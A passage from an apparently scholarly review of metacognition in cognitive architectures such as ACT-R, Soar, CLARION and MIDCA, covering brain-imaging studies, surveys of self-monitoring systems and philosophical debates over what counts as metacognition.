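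These comparisons with human behaviour are detailed, but they measure game play rather than metacognitive judgments. A close match between the players' learning and the Controller's supports the theory of tuning, but it does not show that either the players or the model represent their own performance.

Brendan Conway-Smith and Robert West study metacognition itself, but so far their work is a proposal without data from people. *A hierarchical model of metacognition* starts from the basic units of cognition and builds up a series of ways those units can act on one another, with a working ACT-R model of each. *Metacognitive Modeling* compares their account with theories from psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. *Metacognitive threshold* (2023) deals with how strong a mental state must be before a person notices it, and suggests that training could lower this threshold by turning practised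 instructions into fast rules.

Conway-Smith argued in 2026 that a single learning mechanism contributes to motor, cognitive and metacognitive skill, and that practised control of attention can run largely outside working memory. Conway-Smith leaves it to future research to compare the proposed stages of learning with data from metacognitive training, and to check whether brain activity changes as it does when people learn other skills. The theory makes falsifiable predictions. For instance, if practised control of attention hardly uses working memory, remembering a string of digits should disrupt a beginner's attention more than an expert's.

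### Reflection in the brain scanner

Researchers can also use ACT-R to predict brain activity, because they have matched its modules with regions of the brain. According to *A central circuit of the mind* (Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, 2008), activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex reflects retrieval from declarative memory, and activity in part of the parietal cortex reflects changes to a person's mental representation of a problem. Running a model produces a timeline of when each module is active. Blood flow lags brain activity by several seconds, so researchers adjust the timeline for this delay and compare it with the signal from a scanner.

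This method worked well for routine mathematics, but less well when people had to rethink what they were doing. Anderson, Betts and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive and Metacognitive Activity in Mathematical Problem Solving*, taught students to solve "pyramid problems" such as 9$3. The first number is the starting point and the second is how many numbers to add, each one less than the last, so 9$3 is 9 + 8 + 7, or 24. Now and then the students met an exception, such as X$4 = X. (The answer is 2, because 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2.)

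Some brain regions were equally active for routine problems and exceptions, and more active while students solved a problem than while they studied its solution afterwards. The researchers called this pattern cognitive. Other regions were more active for exceptions than for routine problems, and equally active while students solved a problem and while they studied its solution. The researchers called this pattern metacognitive, but the exceptions were too rare for them to determine what caused it.

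Wintermute, Betts and colleagues therefore used many more exceptions in *Brain Networks Supporting Execution of Mathematical Skills versus Acquisition of New Mathematical Competence* (2012), and analysed the scans of 36 people. Some exceptions, such as 208$3, had awkward numbers but needed only the usual method. Others, such as X$4 = 30, needed a new method, usually trying values of X until one worked. The metacognitive network included the angular gyrus and middle temporal gyrus, towards the side and back of the brain, and areas at the front of the prefrontal cortex.

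This network responded mainly to the need for a new method. Difficulty cannot explain this, because problems that had only awkward numbers were harder. People took 14.7 seconds on average to solve them and got 73.5% right, compared with 11.7 seconds and 77.9% for problems that needed only a new method. As people practised the exceptions, activity fell in the metacognitive network but not in the cognitive one. Activity in the angular and middle temporal gyri while people studied feedback on their errors predicted whether they would later master that type of problem.

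Wintermute and colleagues remarked that there were no good models of metacognitive processing to explain such results. Anderson and Fincham set out to build one in *Extending problem-solving procedures through reflection* (2014). They scanned 75 people, some aged 12 to 14 and the rest adults, and used a statistical method to find when the pattern of brain activity changed during each problem. The method identified four stages: encoding the problem, planning, solving and responding.

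To model these stages, Anderson and Fincham added a Metacognitive module to ACT-R. It can hold the steps of a procedure, change them, create new ones and rehearse them. Rules in ACT-R cannot read other rules, so the model works on a declarative description of its procedure. For X$4 = 30, it could replace the step that starts from a given number with one that tries out a number. The model accounted for differences in how long the stages lasted across 128 problems. It also predicted activity in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, which Anderson and Fincham associate with the new module. The adolescents seemed to differ from the adults in background knowledge and fluency at calculation, but not in the ability to modify a procedure.

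The new module conflicts with the Common Model, whose makers want ordinary memories and rules to handle reflection. The scans show that certain regions are more active when people revise a method, but they do not settle the disagreement. Those regions could contain special machinery for reflection, or they could support a more general ability that reflection uses heavily. Stocco (2010) linked the front of the prefrontal cortex to interpreting instructions for unfamiliar combinations of arithmetic operations. Revising a procedure also requires interpreting new steps, so both tasks could use the same ability. Wintermute and colleagues themselves used "metacognitive" broadly, to include processes such as drawing analogies.

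How Anderson and Fincham built their model also weakens the evidence from its fit. They used the stages they had found in the scans to guide the model's design, then used the model to improve their analysis of the scans. The model's detailed predictions could still have failed, but success on a new kind of problem with new participants would be more convincing.

### What a good fit shows

Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a program can match a person. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also reaches them by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. A pocket calculator and a child who counts on her fingers are weakly equivalent when they both add 5 and 2 and get 7.

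Response times can help show which steps people take. ACT-R's adding model takes half a second to add 2 to 5, and would take another fifth of a second for each further number it counted. If children's times rise steadily in the same way, that is some evidence that they are counting too. But a model that retrieved every answer might also be slower on larger sums, because it had practised them less. John Anderson raised a general version of this problem in 1978, during a dispute over whether people think in mental images. He argued that theories with different kinds of mental representation can usually predict the same behaviour, if the theorist is free to choose the processes that go with each kind.

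Architectures limit that freedom but do not remove it. An ACT-R modeller can often adjust the retrieval threshold, the noise and the time scale, and also writes the model's rules, which do not count as numerical parameters. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) raises the related problem of irrelevant specification. A program needs many details before it can run, and if they are not part of the theory, it is hard to tell whether the theory or the details explain a good fit. The article also concludes that Soar did not stand up to close empirical testing as a unified theory, though it assessed a version without today's separate memories for facts and episodes.

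A long debate about animals has shown that the free choice of mechanism is an especially serious problem for self-monitoring. In experiments by J. David Smith and colleagues, monkeys judged whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots, and could skip the trial with a third response. They skipped mainly when the density was close to the border between dense and sparse. People given the same task behaved in much the same way, and said they skipped when they felt unsure. This similarity does not by itself show that the monkeys felt unsure too.

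A simple learning model can produce the same pattern without any measure of its own uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and skipping earns 0.6. An animal that is right 95% of the time on boxes far from the border averages 0.95 points by answering, but at the border it is right only half the time and averages 0.5. A learner that tracks the average reward for each response at each density will learn to skip the trials at the border and answer the rest. ACT-R could do this by learning utilities for a separate set of rules at each density, with nothing in working memory that represents doubt.

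Smith and colleagues recognised the problem and designed harder tests. In some, the animals received feedback only after a whole block of trials, which makes it difficult to learn the value of each response separately. Mike Le Pelley replied in 2012 that simple reinforcement learning could also explain those results. Robert Hampton used a different test in 2001. Monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then, before the test pictures appeared, chose whether to take a memory test. They did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Nothing on the screen when they chose could have indicated whether they remembered the picture, so their choice probably depended on something internal, such as the strength of the memory. A learning model could also respond to that strength, but only if it had a signal about its own memory, which the simple model of the dots task lacks.

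Defenders of cognitive architectures reply to doubts about fit by requiring a model to match several kinds of evidence. When a child adds 5 and 2 by counting, mistakes should often be off by one, such as 8 instead of 7. A child who retrieves the answer from memory is more likely to give the answer to a related problem, such as 10, from 5 times 2. The two methods should also place different demands on the brain region that ACT-R associates with retrieval, because the adding model pauses for retrieval four times per sum. A model that has to match times, errors and scans with the same settings has far fewer ways to succeed than one that only has to produce the right answers.

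The same approach applies to the three ACT-R models that all end up counting on difficult sums. The model that responds to a failure signal should be slow, because it starts counting only after a retrieval fails. The model with learned utilities and the model with a stored belief about its memory can both start counting immediately, but they should react differently to advice. If the advice is that their memory for these sums is now reliable, the model with the belief could change its strategy on the next sum, whereas the model with learned utilities would have to learn from new rewards. Pylyshyn regarded this kind of sensitivity to information as a sign that a process depends on what a person believes rather than on fixed machinery. In Reder's experiments, advice changed how often people searched their memories, which learned utilities alone would not explain. Recently seeing part of a question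 also changed how often they searched, which a stored belief about one's memory would not explain.

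## Surveys of self-monitoring in built architectures

ACT-R and Soar are two of roughly three hundred cognitive architectures, and many of the others have some way to monitor their own processing. Researchers have counted these architectures in two large reviews, which help show how common self-monitoring is, what form it takes and whether it improves performance.

### Two counts

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, listed 195 architectures from earlier surveys, online catalogues and Google Scholar. They kept 84 that had been built, and generally required at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. About a third of the 84 supported metacognition, and most of these were symbolic architectures or hybrids with a large symbolic part.

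Kotseruba and Tsotsos looked mainly for systems that gather data about their own operation, analyse the data and adjust themselves. They name Soar among the systems that gather data about their resources, their knowledge of the current task and their past solutions. They discuss ACT-R mainly for its models of other people's beliefs. In one of these, a robot on patrol works out that its human partner may have forgotten a change of orders and reminds her. Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude that researchers have shown metacognition to be useful only in limited domains, such as playing Othello, stacking blocks and solving letter-string puzzles.

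The count of metacognitive architectures does not separate what an architecture provides from what a programmer added to one model, because published descriptions often leave this unclear. An architecture could therefore count as metacognitive because of a single unusual model.

Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, asked the narrower question of how architectures record their own processing and later use that record. They searched 16 databases and narrowed 5,689 results to 101 relevant reports. Each report had to describe a specific technique by which an architecture monitors, models and inspects its own processing as it runs, to improve its performance. The record also had to place events in time. The review excluded systems that attached a level of confidence to each thought without recording when the thought occurred,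 and systems that recorded only their actions in the outside world. Reports had to be mainly in English and to have appeared in a scientific journal or book, at a conference or workshop, or as a dissertation.

Nolte and colleagues report 36 passing architectures in their summary, but 35 and 37 elsewhere. One person screened each search result, except in doubtful cases, so another team might have produced a slightly different list.

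The two teams disagree even about the same architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos name six that keep records of their solutions, but Nolte and colleagues accept only four of them, including Soar. They reject Companions because it compares theories about the outside world and does not monitor its own reasoning, and GLAIR because it turns past reasoning into shortcut rules without recording when the reasoning took place.

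A looser definition would change the totals far more. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 proposal to count any decision process as metacognitive if it takes the input or output of another decision process. Ordinary planning would then qualify, and so would most architectures. Cox and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Nolte and colleagues chose definitions that a machine can satisfy and asked readers to set aside whether machines really think. Their total is useful for comparing designs, but it isn't evidence that machines think.

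### How Soar and ACT-R qualified

Nolte and colleagues include Soar in their list because it has episodic memory. They note that Soar's record of its own processing appears to be a side effect of this general memory. Soar's response to an impasse, which is to create a substate, is better evidence that it monitors itself, but they did not include Soar for this reason, because episodic memory does not record substates.

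According to Nolte and colleagues, Soar can omit substates because an agent can reconstruct them from what it does store. This would work only while the agent's rules stayed the same. Once the blocks agent has learned a rule from its tie, rerunning the decision would not reproduce the tie.

ACT-R doesn't automatically keep a record like Soar's, but it qualifies because of what modellers have built with it. In a 2012 model by David Reitter and Christian Lebiere, for example, ACT-R stores episodes of its problem-solving, along with the strategy it used and whether the strategy worked. It blends the episodes that share a strategy into an estimate of how well that strategy usually works. A rule's utility, by contrast, isn't calculated from stored episodes.

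### What the records contain

About 56% of the architectures on the list record their processing in symbols, and about 22% add numbers such as confidence levels. Only one uses numbers alone. Most record a series of events, such as retrievals or inferences, with the inputs and outputs of each.

Meta-AQUA, a program that interprets stories, also records how one step led to another. In one example, being out of petrol makes possible an inference, which results in the belief that the driver should have filled up when the tank was low. The table lists some of the uses Nolte and colleagues found for such records.

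| System | What it records | What it does with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-AQUA, which interprets stories | The steps of its reasoning and the links between them | Finds the gap in its knowledge behind a misunderstanding, and sets a goal to fill it |
| Metacat, which solves puzzles with strings of letters | Its main ideas and dead ends | Suppresses an idea that keeps failing |
| SCADS, which models how young children learn to add | The steps it took in earlier sums | Finds and deletes redundant steps |
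| A 2002 system by Kennedy and Sloman, which defends itself against tampering | The rules it tests and fires | Notices when an expected rule does not fire, and tries to restore it from a backup |
| Soar | Snapshots of working memory | Replays similar situations to avoid repeating an action |

Nolte and colleagues know of only one system, Metacat, that stores a failure as a separate event. Other systems search their records afterwards for signs of failure. ACT-R and Soar have less need to search for some kinds of failure, because a failed retrieval or an impasse immediately puts a signal in working memory.

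The published reports often leave out details of how these systems work. Nolte and colleagues found no information on nearly a third of the details they looked for. For instance, they could not determine how Metacat identifies which events are important enough to store.

### Monitoring from a separate layer

Just over half of the architectures on the list have a separate layer for metacognition, as in Nelson and Narens's two-level scheme. Nearly a fifth use the same machinery for cognition and metacognition, the design Laird and colleagues propose for the Common Model.

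Cox and colleagues' MIDCA has two layers. The lower layer perceives the world, interprets it, checks its goals, commits to new ones, plans and acts. After each of these phases, the upper layer runs a complete cycle. Its input is a record of the lower layer's activity, including the current goal and plan, any surprises, and any explanations for them.

Cox and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated gardener that must kill invasive plants and protect native ones. The gardener's description of spraying omits that the herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When the gardener sprays an invasive plant, the native plant next to it dies. The lower layer detects the loss but cannot explain it. The upper layer contains an expectation that an explanation will follow every such surprise, so it detects that the lower layer's reasoning has failed. It then retrieves a stored pattern that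 fits: if the gardener sprayed and nobody else was nearby, its knowledge of spraying is incomplete. The upper layer sets a goal of learning more about spraying, runs a learning program on examples from failed plans, and corrects the description.

An ACT-R or Soar agent could not repair one of its rules this way, because its rules cannot read other rules. Laird and colleagues deliberately accept this restriction, writing that it prevents complete self-knowledge but keeps processing efficient and fits neural models of memory.

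Using a separate layer for monitoring raises the question of what monitors that layer. The SALS architecture has five layers, each of which monitors the one below. Kennedy and Sloman's system has two upper layers that monitor each other. Soar uses further substates instead of extra layers. In practice, designs with and without separate layers are more similar than they look. MIDCA's layers go through matching phases, and Meta-AQUA explains its own reasoning with the same method it uses to explain stories. Cox and colleagues themselves say that metacognition may not need a separate module.

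MIDCA's history also shows that a survey can credit an architecture with abilities before its programs fully implement them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos had already named MIDCA among the architectures that record their own solutions. But *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019), by Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, reports that until recently most of the work on MIDCA had gone into the lower layer. Cox and colleagues describe their 2021 version as the first complete implementation of the upper layer's cycle, though parts of it existed earlier.

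### Certainty in CLARION

CLARION has subsystems for action, general knowledge, motivation and metacognition. Sun, Zhang and Mathews (2005) explain in *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture* that the metacognitive subsystem can set goals, choose methods of reasoning and learning, and change settings such as the learning rate. Its monitoring buffer holds information about how the other subsystems are performing.

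One item in the buffer is the relative strength of each leading conclusion, which is its strength divided by the total strength of all the competing conclusions, including itself. If the strongest conclusion has a strength of 6 and its only rival has a strength of 2, its relative strength is 6/8, or 0.75. If it instead has three rivals with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, its relative strength is 6/18, or about 0.33. A relative strength is easier to interpret than an ACT-R activation because it already includes a comparison with the rivals.

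Sun and colleagues used relative strength to model an odd result from a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe. She gave 134 students a puzzle in the form of a story, and every ten seconds they rated from 0 to 10 how close they felt to the answer. Just before answering, the 43 students who answered correctly gave lower ratings than the 44 who answered incorrectly. Metcalfe suggested that the successful students had thought of several plausible answers, which made them less certain but more likely to find the right one.

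In the simulation, the average final rating was 3.3 for correct answers and 5.2 for wrong ones, so the model reproduced the direction of Metcalfe's result. But Sun and colleagues had built Metcalfe's explanation into the model by giving some simulated students only a few rules for generating answers, and others more. The result shows that her explanation would produce the pattern and that CLARION can express it as one subsystem monitoring another, but it doesn't independently test whether the students' minds worked that way. A program without a metacognitive subsystem would give the same ratings if it divided one strength by the total.

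### Does self-monitoring improve performance?

Nolte and colleagues found quantitative ablation tests for only six architectures, about 17% of their list. These tests compared each system's performance with its record of processing switched on and off. Five of the six did better with the record on. One test used a tutoring program, built on the CARINA architecture, that recommended learning materials while more and more of them became unavailable. In one comparison, 98% of the items the program retrieved were valid when it recorded its own memory events, compared with 71% when it did not.

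Reitter and Lebiere's ACT-R model was the exception. A memory of how well its strategies had worked generally made it perform worse on its problem-solving task, and helped only when the researchers randomised the problems or made them smaller.

Some systems cannot run without their self-monitoring component. In 5% of its runs, SCADS rearranges the steps of its addition method, and it keeps a new version if it is consistently more efficient. Without the record of its earlier sums, SCADS would probably stop learning, leaving no working model of learning to compare it with. Its developers instead compared it with children and found that it discovered the same strategies. This supports SCADS as a model of how children learn, but does not isolate what the record contributes.

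Nobody had tested any two of the listed architectures' records against each other, so the review cannot rank the designs. The tasks were also very simple. Nolte and colleagues found only one real-world experiment, in which a robot played games about as hard as noughts and crosses.

Even successful comparisons may not isolate the benefit of metacognition. Cox and colleagues tested MIDCA's gardener in two experiments of 2,000 random trials each, with 1 to 20 goals per trial. The gardener with metacognition achieved more of its goals than a standard one, and its advantage was larger when 75% of the plants were native than when 60% were. But the standard gardener could not learn or reject a harmful goal. It kept killing native plants because nothing corrected its knowledge of the herbicide. A gardener that ran the same learning program after every failed plan, with no record of its own reasoning,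 might have done just as well.

Cox and colleagues call a comparison with such a gardener "problematic" because they consider deliberate, goal-directed learning metacognitive in itself. But their experiment cannot separate the benefit of self-monitoring from that of learning. Nolte and colleagues still cite it among the tests in which self-monitoring helped.

A model's score can also improve through a process that represents nothing about itself. For example, an ACT-R model can learn through its hidden utilities to stop relying on a poor memory. A worse score does not show that self-monitoring is absent, either. Reitter and Lebiere's model kept the same kind of record of its strategies whether the record helped or hurt its performance on a problem.

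## Whether this self-monitoring counts as metacognition

An ACT-R model that starts counting when it cannot recall a sum has detected a failure in its own processing and changed what it does. Researchers disagree about whether this is metacognition. Much of the debate has been about animals, especially monkeys that skip difficult tests, but the proposed definitions apply equally to programs, which are easier to inspect.

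### Controlling a process and representing it

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that researchers use "metacognition" for two kinds of process. Executive processes control other processes, for instance by directing attention, resolving conflicts or calling up memories. Metarepresentational processes represent a person's own mental states, as in the thought "I'm not sure I remember this". Carruthers argues that much executive control works without representing any mental state. Someone may say "I was trying to remember what was on the screen", but the memory search need only have represented the screen and what was on it. An ACT-R model's request for the number after 6 is similar, since both the request and the chunk it retrieves are about numbers.

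Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative Metacognition* that a metacognitive process must be about another process, not just control it. Attention controls perception, for example, but is not called metacognition. The brain also checks unattended perceptions and memories for relevance, but it assesses their content, such as whether a noise matters. ACT-R's activation closely resembles this relevance check, since it estimates how likely a fact is to be needed.

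Accounts of metacognition also differ on how much the representation must include. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan attributes to Carruthers the strict view that metacognition requires thinking about one's own mind using concepts of mental states, such as memory or uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams describe two weaker options. A creature might represent its mental states without concepts, much as people perceive a texture they have no word for. Or it might think about a mental state without recognising it as one, as a walker can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape without recognising it as a bear. Both still require the creature to represent the state in some way.

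In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people learn about their own attitudes by using the same ability they use to understand other people. On that account, the ACT-R/E robot that helped people retell a story had part of what metacognition needs, because it represented someone else's memory failure. It would still have to apply the same kind of model to itself.

### Evaluating without representing

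Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defends a weaker requirement. She argues that a creature can evaluate how its own thinking is going, and act on the result, without representing its mental states as mental states. She calls this procedural metacognition. It relies on features of the processing, such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives come to mind, rather than on what the answer is about. These features produce feelings, such as uncertainty, that guide the decision to continue or stop. Conceptual metacognition relies instead on beliefs about oneself and the task.

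In *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, Proust (2007) lists further differences between the two. A metacognitive evaluation is causally close to the activity it evaluates. Metarepresentations can enter into any kind of inference and can be nested without limit, as in "I believe that I doubt that I remember". ACT-R's failure signal has the causal closeness but not the other properties. The chunk in which a model records that it usually fails to recall sums above 10 lacks that closeness but has the other properties, since the model can combine it with other facts long after the failures.

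Proust describes a mechanism that compares features of the processing with a threshold and produces a positive or negative feeling. ACT-R's retrieval threshold and failure signal have a similar structure. But an ACT-R modeller usually sets the threshold, whereas Proust's agent learns its standards. It learns how well it generally does at a type of task, how far to trust itself on a particular trial, and how confident it must be for an attempt to be worthwhile given the rewards.

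An experiment on rats by Adam Kepecs and colleagues suggests how to tell whether behaviour depends on a system's own processing or on the task. The rats identified the main smell in a mixture, then had to wait several seconds for a reward or start again. The same mixture led to right choices on some trials and wrong ones on others, and the rats' willingness to wait differed between the two, which the smell alone could not explain. An ACT-R model can pass a comparable test. Because activation is noisy, it may recall the sum of 8 and 7 on one run and fail on the next. A model with a rule for failed retrievals counts only when retrieval fails, while a model with a rule to count whenever the sum exceeds 10 counts on both runs.

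Carruthers and Williams prefer to explain skipping in animals by the animals' sense of risk. On their account, a monkey facing a hard choice imagines each response, expects a boring delay, and likes the skip option better. They cite capuchin monkeys, which did not use the skip option well when a guess had a 50% chance of success, but began to use it well when there were six options and a guess succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also cite a 2019 study in which Nicholson and colleagues gave people a skipping task and one in which they judged their own confidence. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated, and autistic adults did worse than others only on the confidence judgments.

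Proust's theory predicts this kind of dissociation. She cites a study of children aged three and a half whose eye movements over a confidence scale tracked whether they had answered correctly, although their explicit ratings did not. Both sides can therefore accept that people have two abilities and still disagree about whether the simpler one is metacognition, and further dissociations of this kind will not settle that dispute. Carruthers and Williams concede that the simpler ability could be a separate form of metacognition, but see little reason to classify it that way.

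Josef Perner raised a subtler objection, which Langland-Hassan discusses. A monkey that skips a trial may be judging only that the trial is difficult. That judgment depends on the monkey's abilities but is still about the trial, just as "this room is hot" depends on the speaker's body but is about the room. Similarly, an ACT-R model's failure signal might amount to "8 plus 7 is hard" and not "I have forgotten 8 plus 7". Langland-Hassan answers that a thinker can learn to get from the first kind of judgment to the second by following the rule that if a question is very difficult, one should believe that one doesn't know the answer. A modeller could give ACT-R a similar rule that, after a failed retrieval, stores a chunk recording that the model does not know 8 plus 7. Other rules could then use that chunk to determine whether the model asks for help.

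### Definitions written for machines

Nolte and colleagues call a cognitive system metacognitive if it "exploits self-models in its interaction with itself". A self-model can be anything from a detailed map of the system's software to simple statistics about its behaviour, but a robot's model of its own body does not count. They define a metacognitive *experience* more narrowly, as an internal model of the system's own processes that the system can deliberately access and inspect.

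Conway-Smith and West start from the architecture and treat metacognition as its basic units acting on one another. In ACT-R, the units that act are rules, which can act on anything in working memory, including a failure signal.

Conway-Smith has since set a higher standard for metacognitive control, drawing on a 2025 paper by Lange. In Lange's example, Lucy controls her thoughts to find a coffee shop, which is ordinary cognitive control because her goal concerns the shop. If she instead aims to keep her attention on her breath, the control is metacognitive because her goal concerns a mental process. Lange proposed the distinction for mindfulness. Conway-Smith extends it to other skills and adds that control driven only by feelings is not a robust example of metacognitive control. A model that counts to find the sum falls short of this standard. It would come closer to meeting it with a goal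 chunk for checking whether it can still retrieve the sum, even if that goal served the larger one of getting the right answer.

In *Metacognition for a Common Model of Cognition* (2018), by contrast, Kralik, Lee and colleagues define metacognition by how processes are connected. They divide processes into perception, decision and action, and count a process as metacognitive if and only if it receives input from, or sends output to, another process of its own type. "Decision" covers nearly everything between perceiving and acting, including reasoning, learning and planning. Cox and colleagues rejected this proposal as too broad.

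Kralik and colleagues describe three categories of metacognition. In the first, a process takes its input from other decision processes and controls them, as when a person decides whether to rely on habit or planning. In the second, a process uses the results of other decisions to choose an action itself, as in much social reasoning. In the third, a process takes information from perception and passes it to other decision processes. This third category makes their definition broad. If a delivery robot reads a sign saying that the lift is out of order, and one process passes this to another that plans the route, the robot has metacognition under this definition, even though the information is about the lift and not about the robot's own processing.

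### The 2025 proposal for the Common Model

Rosenbloom co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the 2025 proposal by Laird and colleagues, but the later proposal uses a different criterion. It defines metacognition as reasoning over explicit representations, in working memory, of the agent's own cognitive abilities and processes. The information has to be about the agent's cognition; the route it takes is not enough. It does not have to be true, since Laird and colleagues say that metacognition in general can involve mistaken theories, such as a person's reasoning about their supposed extrasensory perception.

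The proposal makes three kinds of information available to the Common Model's existing rules.

Every module would have a status buffer, including procedural memory and working memory. Besides success and failure, a buffer could report confidence in a result, part of an answer (such as its first letter), or a sign that memory holds an answer the search has not found. Perception could signal surprise or a failure to recognise part of a scene. Working memory could report how desirable the current situation is.

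Status buffers describe only the present, so the agent would also have an episodic memory, which it could use to reconstruct earlier reasoning. Finally, working memory would hold imagined past and future situations, marked so that the agent does not confuse them with reality.

ACT-R and Soar already have several of these features.

| Feature | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Status of modules such as declarative memory | Yes | Yes |
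| Status of procedural memory | No | Yes, in the substate |
| Status of working memory, such as desirability | No | No |
| Episodic memory | Some of its functions, within the single declarative memory | Yes, as a separate memory |
| Marked hypothetical situations | Only by the modeller's convention | Yes, in substates |

(Sigma has substates too, and something close to a status buffer for working memory, but no separate episodic memory.)

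Laird and colleagues divide an episode of metacognition into initiation, reasoning and termination. In their Wordle example, the signal that "tripe" is uncommon starts the episode. The agent then reasons that such a word is probably familiar only because it was an earlier answer. The episode ends when the agent has rejected "tripe" and is again thinking only about words that fit the puzzle.

The agent's inference could be wrong. If it also worked in a kitchen that served tripe, the word might be familiar from menus, and the agent would have rejected a good guess. Its mistake would be about why its own memory made the word seem familiar. An agent that only followed a rule to reject uncommon, familiar words might make the same guesses, but it could not make this mistake because it would not be explaining the familiarity. Laird and colleagues expect agents to alternate between the two, reasoning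 about themselves when they meet a difficulty and returning to routine once they have learned how to deal with it.

An agent could also learn about itself indirectly, by watching the results of its actions, listening to criticism or even reading a psychology book. Laird and colleagues don't specify most of the knowledge an agent would need to use such information well. They give examples to illustrate the design but report no experiment that tests it.

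### Four cases

The definitions disagree most clearly when applied to particular mechanisms:

- **Hidden activation:** ACT-R updates a number that determines whether a fact is retrievable, and no rule can read it.
- **Failed retrieval:** ACT-R's memory module signals a failure, and a rule responds by counting.
- **Tie:** Soar cannot choose between moves, and its rules try them out in a substate.
- **Reviewed episode:** a Soar agent replays snapshots of an earlier task and finds a step it should not repeat.

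| Definition | Hidden activation | Failed retrieval | Tie | Reviewed episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers: representing one's own mental states as such | No | No | No | Only if the agent represents the episode as its own past thinking |
| Proust: evaluating one's own processing | No, only a cue | Yes, crudely | Partly | Only as conceptual metacognition |
| Nolte and colleagues: using a self-model | Yes | Yes, barely | Yes | Yes |
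| Laird and colleagues: reasoning over explicit representations of one's own cognition | No | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes |
| Conway-Smith and West: units of cognition acting on one another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kralik and colleagues: exchange between processes of one type | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts come almost directly from the researchers. Laird and colleagues use failed retrievals and a tie in chess as examples of how metacognition starts, and Kralik and colleagues name Soar among the systems with metacognition. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and for a few of them the opposite verdict would also be reasonable.

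Hidden activation meets Nolte and colleagues' general definition because it is a statistic about the system's behaviour that the system uses to regulate itself. It would fail their test for a metacognitive experience, since the model cannot inspect it. It also fits "data about memory held in memory", a phrase Kralik and colleagues use to illustrate metacognition in the broadest sense. But if this is enough, a library catalogue that moves popular books to the top of its search results comes close to qualifying. Laird and colleagues avoid that result by requiring the information to reach working memory.

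The tie is a hard case for Proust's account. She endorses Robert Hampton's rules for experiments on animals, one of which excludes responses that merely reflect competition between options, and a tie is a competition that no option has won. However, the agent does more than pick the option that attracts it most. It responds to the lack of a winner by starting a new process, and so regulates its own decision-making, but the trials that follow evaluate moves and not the agent's processing. For Carruthers, resolving conflicts is a standard example of executive control, and the word "tie" in the substate does not change this unless the agent understands a tie as a state of its own mind.

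Reviewing a past episode looks most like human reflection, but how well it qualifies as metacognition depends on what the agent recalls. Soar's snapshots mostly describe the task and omit the substates in which the agent was undecided. The robot with the leftovers is reviewing a decision if it recalls choosing to shut the refrigerator door and compares that choice with an alternative, but not if it recalls only that the door was shut. Laird and colleagues' criterion works best when applied to individual structures like these, because having an episodic memory does not show what an agent uses it to think about.

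Langland-Hassan warns that counting every internal monitor as metacognitive has absurd results. Swatting a fly would count, because the brain constantly predicts and corrects its own movements. This is a good reason to reject the loosest definitions when comparing architectures, since almost every program would meet them. But under the strictest definition, a model that ignores its failed retrievals and one that responds to them would both lack metacognition, even though this difference affects what each can do.

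### If the symbols are about nothing

There is also a more general argument against all four cases, based on intentionality. Metacognition is cognition *about* cognition. If a program's symbols are not really about anything, they cannot be about its own processing, so the program cannot have metacognition.

This argument applies directly to Carruthers and to Laird and colleagues, who define metacognition by what a representation is about. It also applies to Nolte and colleagues, because a self-model has to be a model of something. It does not apply to Kralik and colleagues' definition, which depends only on how information travels between processes.

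How much the argument proves depends on why the symbols are supposed to be about nothing. If the reason is that they are ungrounded, connected only to other symbols, then some symbols could be grounded while others are not. An agent with its camera disconnected could still have grounded symbols for events in its own memory. If Searle is right that no program is enough for intentionality, that applies to the failure signal as much as to the other symbols, and metacognition raises no special difficulty.

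In a stronger version of the argument, the failure signal does refer to a failed search, but the records being searched mean nothing to the program. One could then say that the program has failed to find a record, but not that it has forgotten a fact, and the signal is no more metacognitive than a "file not found" message. Metacognition therefore requires both genuine cognition and a signal that is about it, and showing that a program has one does not show that it has the other.

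### Are internal states easy to refer to?

Defenders of these programs can answer the simpler version by arguing that a program can refer to its own states more easily than to outside objects. To have a symbol for a horse, a program needs a camera and a way to tell horses from mules, but it needs neither to have a signal for a failed search, because the failure produces the signal. The connection is direct and reliable, and the signal helps regulate the search that caused it.

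To illustrate the advantage, suppose the rules tell the clerk who ran ACT-R on paper to write an unfamiliar mark whenever she looks through the cards and finds no match. She could soon work out what the mark means because it always follows an unsuccessful search, but she could not work out in the same way that the other marks stand for numbers. This shows that the room contains everything needed to interpret the failure mark. It does not refute Searle, because the clerk's understanding is not the program's.

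A signal with a reliable cause is not necessarily a representation that can be wrong. ACT-R's failure signal appears whenever no suitable fact reaches the threshold. If the signal means only that, it can hardly be mistaken, and is more like smoke from a fire than a belief. If it means that the model never learned the fact, it is false whenever the fact is stored but too weak to retrieve. The rule that starts counting would work equally well under either interpretation, so the problem raised by the robot that treats mugs as blocks also applies to signals inside the system.

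Soar's experimental recognition signal is a better candidate because it comes before the search and is used to predict whether the search will succeed. If the signal appears and the search finds nothing, the prediction is wrong, whatever caused the signal. A model could also learn to rely on a signal because doing so improved its results, which would give the signal its own history of the kind Dretske and Millikan look for. Langland-Hassan mentions a related proposal by Nicholas Shea, who uses a representation's function to argue that one brain signal can represent the content of another without concepts.

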